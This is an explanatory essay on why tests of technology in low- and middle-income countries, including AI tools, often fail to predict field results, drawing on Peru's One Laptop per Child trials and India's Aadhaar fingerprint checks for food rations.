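# What field deployments of development technology reveal about evaluating AI outside the lab

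## Pilots, field deployments and what a test result can claim

Development technology is the information and communication technology that governments, charities and companies use to improve health, schooling, income or public services in low- and middle-income countries. Examples include text messages that remind patients to take HIV medicine and phone apps that identify crop diseases for farmers. The research field is called ICTD or ICT4D, which Richard Heeks (2009) defines as "the application of information and communication technologies for international development".

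Hopes for development technology have shifted from one tool to the next. In the 1960s they centred on educational television, and later on the telecentre, a room with internet-connected computers in a poor and usually rural community. Promoters in India called for one in each of the country's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double village incomes. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, reports that most telecentres could not earn their running costs of over $100 a month in a typical rural area, and that many closed within months or years. Yim (2019), in *Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) evaluation*, traces the field's interest in measuring impact to early failures of this kind. Laptops for schoolchildren, as in Peru, and mobile phones raised similar hopes, as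 do AI systems now that can read images or answer questions in ordinary language.

Many of these tools start with a pilot, a small, closely supported trial run before wider use, such as three months of a diagnostic app in two clinics with the developer's engineer on call. A field deployment is use of a tool by its ordinary users, with their ordinary staff, equipment and connections. An example is the same app in 200 clinics, on the clinics' own phones, with no technical support on call. A pilot can meet its organisers' goals without testing how the tool would work in a field deployment. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) describes the digital-health pilots of about 2005 to 2010 as proofs of concept, often meant only to show that an idea was feasible, with little thought for what national use would demand.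 By 2010, Uganda had so many overlapping pilots that a moratorium on digital health projects followed while the health ministry worked on coordinating them.

### Three questions a test may answer

The claim that a tool "worked" may mean that the system gives correct outputs, that people use it well, or that those people end up better off, so a reader needs to know which of these the testers checked. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 experts drew up for builders and funders of AI tools in poorer countries, divides evaluation into model, product, user and impact levels. The product level (whether the product keeps its users) and the user level (whether it changes what they think and do) both concern how people use the tool.

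The standard test of an AI system's outputs is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school math word problems, and a system gets credit when its final answer exactly matches the stored one.

In medicine the known answers are harder to obtain. The reference standard is the judgement or measurement that testers treat as correct when they score a system. For software that reads electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* accepts several, including an ultrasound scan of the heart and a clinician's own reading of the trace. If a clinician reading the same trace supplies the answers, a high score shows that the software agrees with clinicians, including where they are wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence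 Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth, reports one reference standard that detected only 27% of the cases found by examining tissue under a microscope (a sensitivity of 0.27). Reporting guidelines require researchers to describe their reference standard but mostly do not require it to be accurate.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. How far a clinic can trust a positive result also depends on how common the disease is among the people it tests. Suppose developers test software for an eye disease on 500 sick and 500 healthy people, and it flags 450 of the sick and 50 of the healthy. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and nine in ten flags are right. If a clinic then uses the same software to screen 1,000 people, of whom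 10 have the disease, it will flag 9 of the sick and 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only about one flag in twelve will be right, and the clinic will have to refer 108 people to find 9 patients.

Process measures show whether people use a tool well by recording what workers or users do, such as how often a nurse changes a prescription after reading the advice. Outcome measures record what happens to the people the tool should help, such as whether the patient recovers. Process measures can improve without a matching improvement in outcomes. The Center for Global Development warns, for example, that pupils can spend hours on a tutoring app without learning much.

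Evaluating only delivery can nonetheless be reasonable when a digital tool just helps deliver something already known to work. Labrique and colleagues report that one influential framework for mobile health projects favoured this approach, with evaluators measuring, for instance, how many children get a vaccine and how promptly, but not deaths. Few project budgets in the early 2010s could have paid for a study large enough to detect a change in deaths anyway. The approach makes sense for vaccines, which protect a child whether or not a phone reminded the mother. The case for it is much weaker when a tool gives advice, because the quality of the advice is uncertain.

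To find out whether a tool makes people better off, evaluators need to compare their outcomes with what would have happened without it. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool. They might draw 50 schools out of 100 to receive a tutoring program and then compare their test scores with those of the other 50. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. The comparison group can still receive other help. The Center for Global Development notes that the realistic alternative to an AI product may be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper form. An AI tutor that works better than no tutoring may well do worse than a teacher with a worksheet. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) says evaluators should also test what users can do unassisted after a period with the AI, so good homework done with the AI's help would not be enough.

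Education trials mostly report their results in standard deviations (SD), which express the size of an effect relative to the usual spread of scores. HuffPost's *What Is a Large Effect Size?* defines the effect as the difference between the groups' final test scores, adjusted for where they started, divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20 points and pupils with the program finish 2 points ahead, the effect is 0.10 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

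In *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, Evans and Yuan (2022) found a median effect on learning of 0.10 standard deviations among randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries. The education researcher Matthew Kraft found the same median in high-income countries and, according to the Center for Global Development, proposed treating effects under 0.05 as small and those over 0.20 as large. The older, stricter cut-offs that many readers still have in mind come from psychology experiments done mostly on American students more than 50 years ago. Evans and Yuan also found larger effects in small studies than in large ones, which is a reason for caution when a national budget relies on a pilot's result.

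### Two kinds of validity

A test can produce accurate scores and still be poor evidence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers cannot measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as they can height, so they infer it from tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the two classic checks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another, and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else.

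For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at papers from 2024, and practice may have improved since. Still, someone using a leaderboard to choose a tool for a clinic would be relying on tests that seldom covered a whole job.

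External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. A correct finding that a reading program raises scores in Nairobi's private schools may not hold in a rural state school. One common cause of such failures is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use, as when a speech recogniser trained on newsreaders has to transcribe traders in a market. Bean and colleagues point out that examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on their questions is a poor guide to how it will handle awkward numbers.

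For AI, the setting includes the product built around the model. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that whether evidence about a model carries over to a product depends on the product's instructions, interfaces, tools, safeguards and users, and on the consequences of an error. The product may also introduce risks that no test of the model looked for, such as a half-finished transaction. This is a position paper based on practitioners' experience, not an experiment, but the point is hard to dispute. It is the reason for deployment-context evaluation, which tests a tool with the users, equipment, workflow and alternatives present where the tool will be used. For example, a clinic's own nurses might try an app during an ordinary morning's queue.

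### Heeks and the design-reality gap

When a system passes its tests but fails in a district office, the explanation ICTD researchers cite most is one Heeks published in *The Information Society* in 2002. Heeks observed that designers inevitably make assumptions about the place where people will use their system. They assume, for example, that certain records exist, that the power stays on, and that staff want what the ministry wants. Heeks called the mismatch between these assumptions and actual conditions the design-reality gap, and argued that the larger the gap, the greater the risk of failure.

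To find the gap, an assessor takes each of seven dimensions, compares what the design requires with what is in place, and rates the difference. The table shows an imaginary example, a diagnostic app in a rural clinic.

| Dimension | What the designers assumed | What the clinic has |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A record of each patient's age, weight and history | A paper booklet, if the patient brought it |
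| Technology | Power and signal all day | Power until noon, signal near one window |
| Processes | The nurse takes a photograph, waits, then decides | Sixty patients a morning, two minutes each |
| Objectives and values | Staff want to miss fewer cases | Staff want a shorter queue and fear blame for errors |
| Staffing and skills | A trained user on every shift | One trained nurse, who has since moved away |
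| Management systems and structures | A supervisor reads the app's reports | The supervisor works from paper forms |
| Other resources (time and money) | Someone pays for data and repairs | The pilot grant paid, and it has ended |

People on site can narrow the gap between a system and a clinic by changing either one to suit the other. In the working-paper version of *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks calls this local improvisation and names three situations where the gap is likely to be wide: when a system comes from a different country, when a "hard" technical design is used in an office that runs on politics and personal relations, and when a system built for private firms is used in a public agency.

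Heeks sorted the results into three outcomes. In a total failure, the system never goes into use, or its users drop it at once. In a partial failure, it runs but misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a success, most of the groups involved reach their major goals without such effects. He also described a sustainability failure, in which a system starts well but its users later abandon it. The telecentres that opened to good press and closed when they could not cover their costs fit this description. Some of them would have counted as successes in an evaluation that stopped after three months.

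The working paper states flatly that most information systems in developing countries fail, totally or partially. Heeks was more careful in the 2002 article, writing that "no-one knows for certain" how common failure is, because so few projects had been properly evaluated. Confident claims about failure rates therefore deserve caution.

Heeks thought the gap also occurs outside poor countries. When designer and user live in the same city and have worked in similar offices, they share most of their assumptions, and nobody notices them. A designer in Europe and a user in rural Africa share far fewer, so the gap is wider and easier to see.

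The model describes a mismatch but doesn't explain its cause. *The origins of failure* (2016) uses a ration-card system in Kerala, South India, to study why systems that seem well implemented and seem to match their users' view of things still disappoint their most important stakeholders. It proposes tracing the chain of causes beneath each gap. The model's basic idea has lasted, though. According to The Living Library's summary of their report on AI in poorer countries, Akash Kapur and Gillian Rosenberg conclude that adoption is fundamentally a problem of fit with real-world systems, not of what AI models can do.

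### Toyama's rival account

Toyama came to a different conclusion after more than five years at a Microsoft Research lab in India, where he oversaw or took part in over 50 projects. He told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that the vast majority "succeeded as research" but had no effect on the world outside. In the 2011 paper he complains that critics of failed projects produce endless lists, Heeks's frameworks among them, of things to get right next time, such as local partners, local languages and a sound business model. Such lists imply that a good enough design will work anywhere. Toyama uses the term "myth of scale" for the belief that spreading a well-designed technology can by itself solve poverty.

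Toyama's own thesis is that technology amplifies the capacity and intent already present. A tool helps competent, well-meaning people do more, but it also helps corrupt officials, and because its effect is multiplicative, it achieves little where there is almost no capacity. Toyama sees three ways this widens inequality: richer people have better access to technology, they have more skill and better connections to use it with, and they more often have habits of self-improvement that poverty tends to wear away. To illustrate the second, he imagines a researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village who each have a day and a connected computer to raise as much money as possible for charity. Even with identical computers, the researcher would raise more because of greater skill and better connections.

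Toyama's main evidence is telecentres. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and he considers such backing the best single predictor of success. He concedes that the telecentre research is limited in rigour and scale. The high number of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a broadly sympathetic reply to Toyama, points out that most projects fail in Silicon Valley too, where capacity and motivation are plentiful.

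Heeks's dimensions of skills and of objectives and values cover much of what Toyama means by capacity and intent, but the two accounts disagree about what a designer can do when these are lacking. In a badly run clinic with two poorly trained staff, for example, Heeks's model implies that rebuilding the app for those two people, with fewer steps and no need for a signal, would narrow the gap between design and reality and should raise the odds of success. Toyama's account implies that patients would notice little difference, because the clinic has little capacity or intent for even a better app to amplify.

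If a well-run hospital gets a foreign product that fits it poorly, the gap model predicts trouble until someone adapts one to the other, whereas amplification predicts a gain because capable staff will adapt the product to their needs. The two also differ on who benefits most when everyone gets the same tool free. Toyama expects the stronger schools or clinics to pull further ahead, while the gap model allows for a tool that fits the weakest sites best and helps them most.

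An evaluator can check whether results depend on the strength of the site by reporting them separately for strong and weak sites, provided somebody rated the sites before the trial began. Heeks and Toyama both reasoned largely from finished projects, and once the outcome is known it is easy to attribute any failure to a gap between design and reality, or any success to a remarkable manager.

### The chain of conditions

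Toyama's multiplication is a way of speaking, but there is a version with terms that people can measure. For a tool to help someone, several things have to go right in order. It must be available that day. The person or the worker must get a usable input into it, such as a sharp photograph. The output must be correct, somebody must act on it, and the action must work. Write A, U, C, F and W for the share of people who get through each of these stages, counting at each stage only those who got through the one before. The share helped, H, is then the product:

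H = A × U × C × F × W

Suppose a deployment has five stages, and each succeeds for 80% of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 people, 800 find the tool available, 640 get a usable input, 512 receive a correct output, 410 see somebody act on it, and 328, or about 33%, benefit.

A benchmark score estimates only C, usually on clean inputs. If engineers made the outputs perfect and changed nothing else, the share helped would rise from 33% to 41%. Lifting all five stages to 90% would bring it to 59%. One very weak stage keeps the share low however good the model is. With F at 20% and the other four at 80%, only 8% of people benefit, and a flawless model would raise that to about 10%. The formula also helps locate the argument between Heeks and Toyama. Designers have considerable influence over A and U, but F and W depend much more on whether a nurse has the time and authority to act and whether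 the pharmacy has the drug.

Health researchers worked out this arithmetic decades ago. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* (Karim and de Savigny, 2023) traces it to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, which split coverage into stages such as availability, access and first contact. In 1985 Peter Tugwell and colleagues, working independently in Canada, expressed the stages as conditional probabilities: coverage, accuracy of diagnosis, the provider's compliance with guidelines, the patient's adherence, and the efficacy of the treatment. Marcel Tanner and a co-author later drew the losses as a staircase and noted that fixing only one or two steps barely improves the final figure. Published studies often find that under 20% of the people who need a treatment benefit from it, even when it works in over 80% of those who take it properly.

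*Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* (Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier finding that combination drugs with an efficacy of 98% against malaria were only about 38% effective by the time patients had received and taken them. The paper then estimates the share of malaria fevers cured in 43 African countries, multiplying the share of feverish children whose families sought care by the shares who got a given drug, finished the course and were cured by it. The estimates ran from 8% in the worst country to 72% in the best, although much the same medicines were in use across the region. The weakest step differed from country to country. Some inputs were rough. For example, the researchers had to assume that families seek care for malaria as they do for any fever, and that a child who took part of a course got no benefit.

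The formula can mislead when it multiplies averages from different places. If half of a country's clinics manage two of the stages at 100% and the other half manage both at 60%, each stage averages 80%, which suggests that 64% of patients get through both. The actual figure is 100% in the better clinics and 36% in the others, or 68% overall, and the average doesn't show which clinics need attention. When Tugwell and colleagues separated rich patients from poor ones in 2006, they found a similar disparity, with much steeper losses between efficacy and effectiveness in services for the poorest.

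H also doesn't account for harm, or for what people would have done anyway. In the 80% example, 128 of the 1,000 people receive a wrong output, and if staff act on wrong outputs as readily as on right ones, about 100 people get the wrong action. Some of the 328 people the tool helped would have received the right treatment from a nurse without it. If 250 of them would have, the gain is 78 people in 1,000, before subtracting anyone harmed by a wrong output.

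## Laptops in Peruvian primary schools

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) set out to give children in the world's poorest regions a cheap, sturdy computer built for learning. Nicholas Negroponte announced the project, which came from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2005. People called the machine the "$100 laptop", though governments paid about $200. Peru took around 900,000, more than any other country. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) puts Peru's spending per primary pupil at about $438 in 2008, so each laptop cost nearly half as much as a year's schooling.

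The XO laptop ran on Linux with its own graphical interface. Peru's government chose 39 applications for it, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, music programs and programming tools, and added about 200 e-books. In the villages that Cristia and colleagues studied, only 26% of pupils in schools without the program had more than five books at home.

OLPC had five principles: the children own the laptops, they are aged 6 to 12, every child and teacher gets one, the machines connect to each other or to the internet, and the software is free and open source. The designers expected children to learn by exploring the machine and working with one another. OLPC's website gave little guidance on how to fit laptops into lessons or what the teacher should do. Peru planned a 40-hour course for teachers, but the ministry didn't expect much of them. Oscar Becerra, who ran the program until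 2011, said in MPR News' *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (2012) that officials knew from the start they could not improve the teachers. He cited a 2007 census in which more than 90% of Peruvian teachers lacked basic math skills.

### What the pilots measured

Peru's pilot began in June 2007 at a school in Arahuay with 46 pupils. According to *Evaluation of OLPC programs globally* (Nugroho and Lonsdale, 2010), staff reported that absenteeism fell and pupils behaved better towards their classmates. The ministry's report consisted of brief observations, with no comparison school. Arahuay was unusual in already having five computers and an internet connection, but when the server had problems, the project team still had to go to the centre of town to phone for technical help.

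One of the more striking claims was that pupils' ability to analyse texts had risen by almost 60%. OLPC News repeated it in *Impressive and Tantalizing Results from OLPC Peru*, but asked how it had been measured and whether there had been a real control group. In December 2007 the Honolulu Advertiser ran an Associated Press story from Arahuay under the headline *Laptops for the poor prove their worth*. The story quoted a ministry psychologist who was studying the pilot to plan a national rollout already set for March. With that date set, the pilot could affect how Peru distributed the laptops but was unlikely to change the decision to distribute them.

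Pilots elsewhere provided little better evidence. Nugroho and Lonsdale reviewed OLPC evaluations around the world for the Australian Council for Educational Research and found the results mostly anecdotal and positive. Few projects had collected data before the laptops arrived, and a few months was too short to distinguish lasting change from the appeal of a new gadget. In Mali, organisers asked teachers and volunteers to fill in a daily evaluation sheet, but judged the answers biased because respondents thought criticism might endanger the project. Michael Trucano, writing for the World Bank in *What have we learned from OLPC pilots to date?*, compared such pilots to hothouse flowers, which need protected conditions to thrive.

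The first survey with a proper comparison group came in November 2009, when Peruvian schools had had their laptops for less than three months on average. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Experimental Assessment of the Program "One Laptop Per Child" in Peru* (2010) reports that more than 90% of teachers and parents in the laptop schools thought the machines improved education. Test scores had not improved, which was unsurprising so early. Among teachers who had had the laptops for under two months, 69% used them in class at least three days a week, compared with 40% of those who had had them longer. Fading novelty would produce this pattern, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Arahuay had internet access, but only 1.4% of the surveyed laptop schools did. The bank published these findings in July 2010, the same month Peru announced that it would equip every primary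 school with laptops the following year.

### Results after 15 months

Cristia and colleagues returned to these schools in October and November 2010. Their sample was 319 small rural schools. A lottery had assigned 209 of them to receive laptops and the other 110 to wait. Delivery had gone well. The laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others, and 82% of their pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26% of pupils in the other schools.

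The estimated effect on the average of mathematics and language scores was 0.003 SD. The estimate was precise enough to rule out gains above 0.11 SD, roughly the median effect that Evans and Yuan found for education trials in poorer countries. Attendance did not change, and neither did time spent on homework or reading, despite the 200 books.

The researchers also copied the laptops' usage logs, which are a better record than pupils' memories. About half of the children had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and an average session lasted about 40 minutes. Standard programs such as the word processor and browser made up 45% of the applications they opened, games 18% and music 14%. Little of this use had much to do with what the tests covered.

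The one hopeful result came from three tests of general thinking skills (completing visual patterns, listing words that begin with a given letter, and matching symbols to numbers against the clock), on which pupils with laptops scored between 0.09 and 0.13 SD higher. Cristia and colleagues calculated that the average gain, 0.11 SD, equalled about five months of normal development. Becerra called the pattern-test result "spectacular", and several commenters on Educational Technology Debate's *Technology and Child Development* argued that thinking skills mattered more than school tests, which might be measuring the wrong things.

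However, the combined gain was significant only at the 10% level, and pupils in 40% of the schools had received too much time on at least one of the two timed tests. In the later journal version of the study, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) called the evidence on thinking skills inconclusive.

### Ten years of school records

The waiting schools in that trial were due to get laptops once it finished in 2011, so they could no longer serve as a comparison. The original lottery had covered many more schools, and *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used the rest. It followed 531 rural primary schools and their pupils through government records for ten years, with 296 schools assigned to the program and 235 to the control group.

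Every year from 2009 to 2016, the ministry tested second-graders in mathematics and reading. Pooling all eight years, the researchers found a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant. In VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), they report that the data rule out gains larger than 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. Any gain within those limits would count as small on the scale Kraft proposed for education trials.

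The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools, from a base of 87%. This estimate is barely significant at the 10% level after correcting for testing several outcomes, so it is a weak sign of harm. The researchers also followed individual children beyond primary school and found no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school, on test scores in secondary school, or on enrolling in a university. The university result is not very informative because only about 6% of these pupils went on to any higher education.

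Some accounts of the study are more negative because they rely on earlier drafts. One abstract of the working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), reported significant negative effects on completing both primary and secondary school. In the full working paper, pupils in laptop schools were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple outcomes. The published version reports no significant effect on completion.

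The government began sending laptops to the control schools too in 2011, and by 2019 these schools had 0.4 per pupil on average, while the laptop schools lost machines to breakage and theft. The study therefore compares schools that had a laptop for nearly every child with schools that had a few to share. If laptops helped, the shared ones would have helped pupils in the control schools too, and the estimate would be too low.

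As a rough calculation, suppose benefits rise in proportion to the number of laptops per child, and the gap between the two groups was only half a laptop per child throughout. The largest gain consistent with the data would then double, to 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.06 SD in reading. That would be no better than an ordinary education program, and the true gap was much wider in the first years. In a 2026 summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto and colleagues report that their findings hold for those years and for the older pupils who were in school then. The early trial, which had almost no laptops in its control schools, also found no gain.

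### What happened in the classrooms

In November 2013 the researchers surveyed 140 of the schools. In the control schools 28% of teachers had received training in using the XO, and the share was 35 percentage points higher in the laptop schools. Yet teachers in the laptop schools were not significantly better at using the XO, an ordinary computer or the internet. Control teachers used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in the laptop schools used them for only 0.8 hours more. Some of the control teachers' hours would have been on XO laptops by then, which narrows the difference, but 48 extra minutes a week is still a small increase from giving every child a computer.

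Observers in 2009 saw pupils copying text from the blackboard or their notebooks onto the laptop. Only 7% of teachers in that year's survey said they had received any help with teaching methods for the program. Unlike the tutoring programs that have raised scores elsewhere, the laptops' software was not tied to the mathematics and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activity to use for which lesson. Toyama's amplification thesis would predict much the same result in schools with so little teaching capacity to amplify. More of the same training might not have helped, because in the early trial, pupils whose teachers had attended the course did no better relative to the control group than pupils whose teachers had not.

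OLPC had also counted on children learning at home, but VoxDev reports that only about a fifth took their laptops home. Although national policy allowed this, the ministry would not replace a machine that a child lost or badly damaged, and some head teachers kept the laptops at school to protect them. Some parents wrongly believed they would have to pay. When Cristia and colleagues asked parents why a child did not regularly bring the laptop home, 42% said the school forbade it and 27% said they wanted to avoid breakage or theft. Thieves had taken only 0.3% of the laptops.

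### Deliveries and laptop skills as signs of success

Almost every school that was supposed to get laptops got them, and by the end of 2009 there was nearly one per child. Judged by deliveries, the program was a great success. But it lost its effect in the later stages of the chain of conditions described earlier, after the laptops were available, and a delivery count doesn't measure those stages.

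Children's skill with the laptops was more persuasive evidence because it was measured in the children themselves. In the 2013 survey, pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.4 SD higher on tests of using the XO. A program that raised reading scores by that much would be among the best in the field. But the test favoured children who had the machine. Cristia and colleagues had recognised this problem in 2010, when they tested only the laptop group on the XO. They reasoned that control pupils could not be expected to know its unusual interface, and that a Windows test would be unfair to the laptop group.

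Testing such a skill on something else shows whether it is worth having. In 2013 the gain on ordinary computers was much smaller, at 0.17 SD and only marginally significant, and there was no gain in internet skills. The researchers also gave three thinking tests of the same kinds as in 2010 and found no significant gain overall, so the result that had impressed Becerra did not reappear after four years of the program.

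### Did the schools need more time?

A program may show no effect after 15 months because teachers need years to learn how to use a new tool. There is evidence for this from Peru. In a study by Lakdawala and others, cited by Cueto and colleagues, second-grade scores in primary schools that received internet access were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five. The study was not randomized, but it used the same national tests.

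If the laptop schools had been learning in the same way, each new group of second-graders should have done better than the last, relative to the control schools. The yearly estimates rose and fell over eight years with no trend. Each group had the laptops for only about two years before the test, so the comparison shows whether schools improved but is weaker evidence about how long use affects a child. To study long use, the researchers tested fifth- and sixth-graders in 2013 and followed pupils to the eighth-grade exams, and again found no significant gain. The early trial had found higher mathematics scores among sixth-graders, one of several subgroups it examined, but the 2013 tests did not confirm this.

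A second defence is that Peru never really tried OLPC, since most children could not take the laptop home and almost none could go online. Cristia and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every child had taken one home, by assuming that all of the effect came from the 40% who regularly did and scaling it up. The result was 0.01 SD, which they took to mean that a large benefit was unlikely. But scaling up the estimate also widened its margin of error. Gains of up to about 0.28 SD remain possible on that calculation, so it is weak evidence against a large benefit.

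Uruguay offers a better test of the internet half of the argument. Its national Plan Ceibal program gave laptops to pupils in public primary and middle schools and put wireless internet in every public school. In *Technology and Educational Choices* (2024), Yanguas compared age groups with different exposure to the program a decade after it began, and found no effect on enrolling in or finishing high school, or on going to university. The evidence is weaker than Peru's because there was no lottery, and Uruguay is a richer country, but adding the internet connection that Peru's schools lacked did not keep more children in education.

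## Fingerprint checks in Indian ration shops

A pupil in Peru whose laptop stayed in a cupboard still had lessons, but a household in India that fails the fingerprint check at a ration shop may go home without food. India's public distribution system supplies cheap or free grain to around 800 million people through licensed local dealers, and most households it covers are entitled to 5 kg per person per month. Dealers and officials have long diverted some of this grain for sale elsewhere, and governments hoped that checking each customer's identity would stop them.

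The check relies on Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has issued since 2010.

### From enrolment to the shop counter

At enrolment, an operator records a person's ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph, and UIDAI issues the number. Officials then link the number to the household's ration card. When a member of the household comes to the shop, the dealer enters the card number in a point-of-sale machine, picks the member's name and asks them to scan a finger. The machine sends an encrypted copy of the print over the mobile network to UIDAI's servers, which compare it with the print stored under that person's UIDAI number and calculate a similarity score. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the print counts as a match and the dealer can record a sale.

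| Step | What has to go right | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The operator captures clear prints | Later prints match the stored ones poorly |
| Linking | The ration card carries the right Aadhaar number | The machine has nobody to check |
| Reading | The machine has power and the finger leaves a clear print | The customer wipes the finger and tries again |
| Network call | The shop has a signal | The customer waits or comes back another day |
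| Matching | The score is above the threshold | The customer tries another finger, sends a relative or asks for a fallback |
| Sale | The dealer hands over the full ration | The record shows a sale, but the household gets less |

*Analyzing Personalized Policies for Online Biometric Verification* (Sadhwani, Yang and Wein, 2014) defines the false rejection rate as the probability that the system turns away a genuine person, and the false acceptance rate as the probability that it lets an impostor through. Raising the threshold for a match increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances. Suppose that at a threshold of 40 the software rejects 1% of genuine customers and accepts 2% of impostors, and that at 60 it rejects 5% and accepts 0.1%. If 10 of every 10,000 customers are impostors, raising the threshold from 40 to 60 turns away about 400 more genuine customers and stops, on average,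 less than one more impostor. This calculation leaves out any impostors whom a stricter check may deter from trying. Lowering both error rates at once requires more information, such as a clearer image, a second fingerprint or an iris scan.

### What UIDAI's early tests measured

In January 2012, UIDAI announced an accuracy of 99.965% for detecting people who tried to enrol twice, based on checks of all their fingers and both irises (UIDAI 2012). This figure didn't measure how often one finger would match on a cheap reader, which was what ration shops needed to know.

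The authority addressed that question in eight fingerprint trials around India over nine months. They were better than many pilots, testing about 50,000 local residents on the live network. In the most detailed comparison, some 3,500 residents tried a range of scanners, with the threshold set to accept one impostor in 10,000. When everyone used the same finger, either the right thumb or the right index finger, one scanner rejected 13% to 17% of genuine users. When each person used the finger that matched best, it rejected about 2%.

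This led UIDAI to recommend "best finger detection", in which a resident's first check tries all ten fingers and ranks them. The authority's main result from March 2012, quoted by the academic and activist Usha Ramanathan in *The Statesman*, was 99.3% accuracy with two fingers and up to three attempts. The trial was controlled, and the authority's statisticians averaged results from only the 14 better scanners out of 27.

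According to Sadhwani and colleagues, the accuracy figures also exclude the 1.87% of residents who had no finger good enough for a reliable check. If all of them failed the check, the false rejection rate for the whole population would be about 2.6% rather than 0.7%.

STQC, a government laboratory, then tested the scanners. Its *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification* covers 36 combinations of hardware and software, which more than 5,000 residents tried in one Delhi neighbourhood in July 2012. All but three combinations rejected 2% or fewer of the residents who tried them. This supervised test in the capital was a reasonable way to choose equipment, but a poor guide to failure rates among farm labourers in remote villages.

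UIDAI's own experts knew that fingerprints were a weak point. An early UIDAI committee warned that nobody had studied fingerprint quality in India in depth, according to a government reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. In a 2011 interview, UIDAI's director general, R. S. Sharma, said that hard manual work roughens the fingers, so authentication would be a problem, though issuing the ID numbers would not.

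### What happened in shops

The first large-scale failure rates reported from the field were far higher than 0.7%. India's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17, a finance ministry publication, cited rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, though only 6% in Gujarat. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that about 12% of authentications for government services failed. These figures overstate how many people go without rations, because a customer who fails once may succeed at the next try. They also combine matching errors, such as those caused by worn fingertips, with other failures, such as dropped connections.

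Some of the failures came from ignoring the trials' findings. In *Circular No 09 of 2020*, which covers every organisation that uses Aadhaar, not just ration shops, UIDAI complained that some operators insisted on the thumb and, when it failed, tried it again. This was the fixed-finger method that had performed badly in UIDAI's own tests eight years earlier. UIDAI reminded operators that any of the ten fingers would do, and listed worn prints, poor placement and bad images at enrolment among the reasons a finger might fail.

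Other failures happened before the matching software had anything to compare, so a false rejection rate doesn't include them. A machine with a flat battery can't read a finger during a power cut, and a shop without a signal can't reach the server. Slow connections similarly delayed eye screening in some Thai clinics. A household also fails the check if its card has no Aadhaar number or somebody else's, however clear its members' fingerprints are.

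A household cares most about whether it got its food that month. The research organisation IDinsight surveyed ration users in 2017–18 and estimated that Aadhaar-related problems kept about 2% of those in rural Rajasthan from getting their rations in a given month. Other problems, such as shops without stock, kept about 6.5% from getting theirs. Fingerprint checks added a new reason for people to go without rations, though not the main one.

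### The same 2% every month

The harm from a 2% failure rate depends on whether the same households are affected each month. If a million households are each due one ration a month, then in either case 20,000 rations go uncollected each month and 240,000 over a year.

If fingerprint checks deny 2% of one million households their ration each month, the monthly report to the ministry will show the same 2% whether the failures are random or hit the same households every time. If they are random, a household has about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of getting through the year without one. About 215,000 households miss at least one ration, but most of them miss only one, and about 1,500 miss three or more. If the same households fail every month, 20,000 get nothing all year, which for a family of four is a loss of 240 kg of grain, and the other 980,000 never have a problem.

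The evidence suggests that fingerprint checks fail repeatedly for the same people. In UIDAI's trials, a single attempt with the best finger failed about 4.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, three in a row would fail about 0.01% of the time. The actual figure was 2.5%, some 200 times higher, so about half of the people who failed the first attempt also failed the next two. Sadhwani and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for the residents UIDAI had excluded, and found that people with one bad fingerprint tended to have bad prints on all ten fingers. This is an estimate from published summaries, because UIDAI had not released its raw data, but it fits what officials had said about manual labourers.

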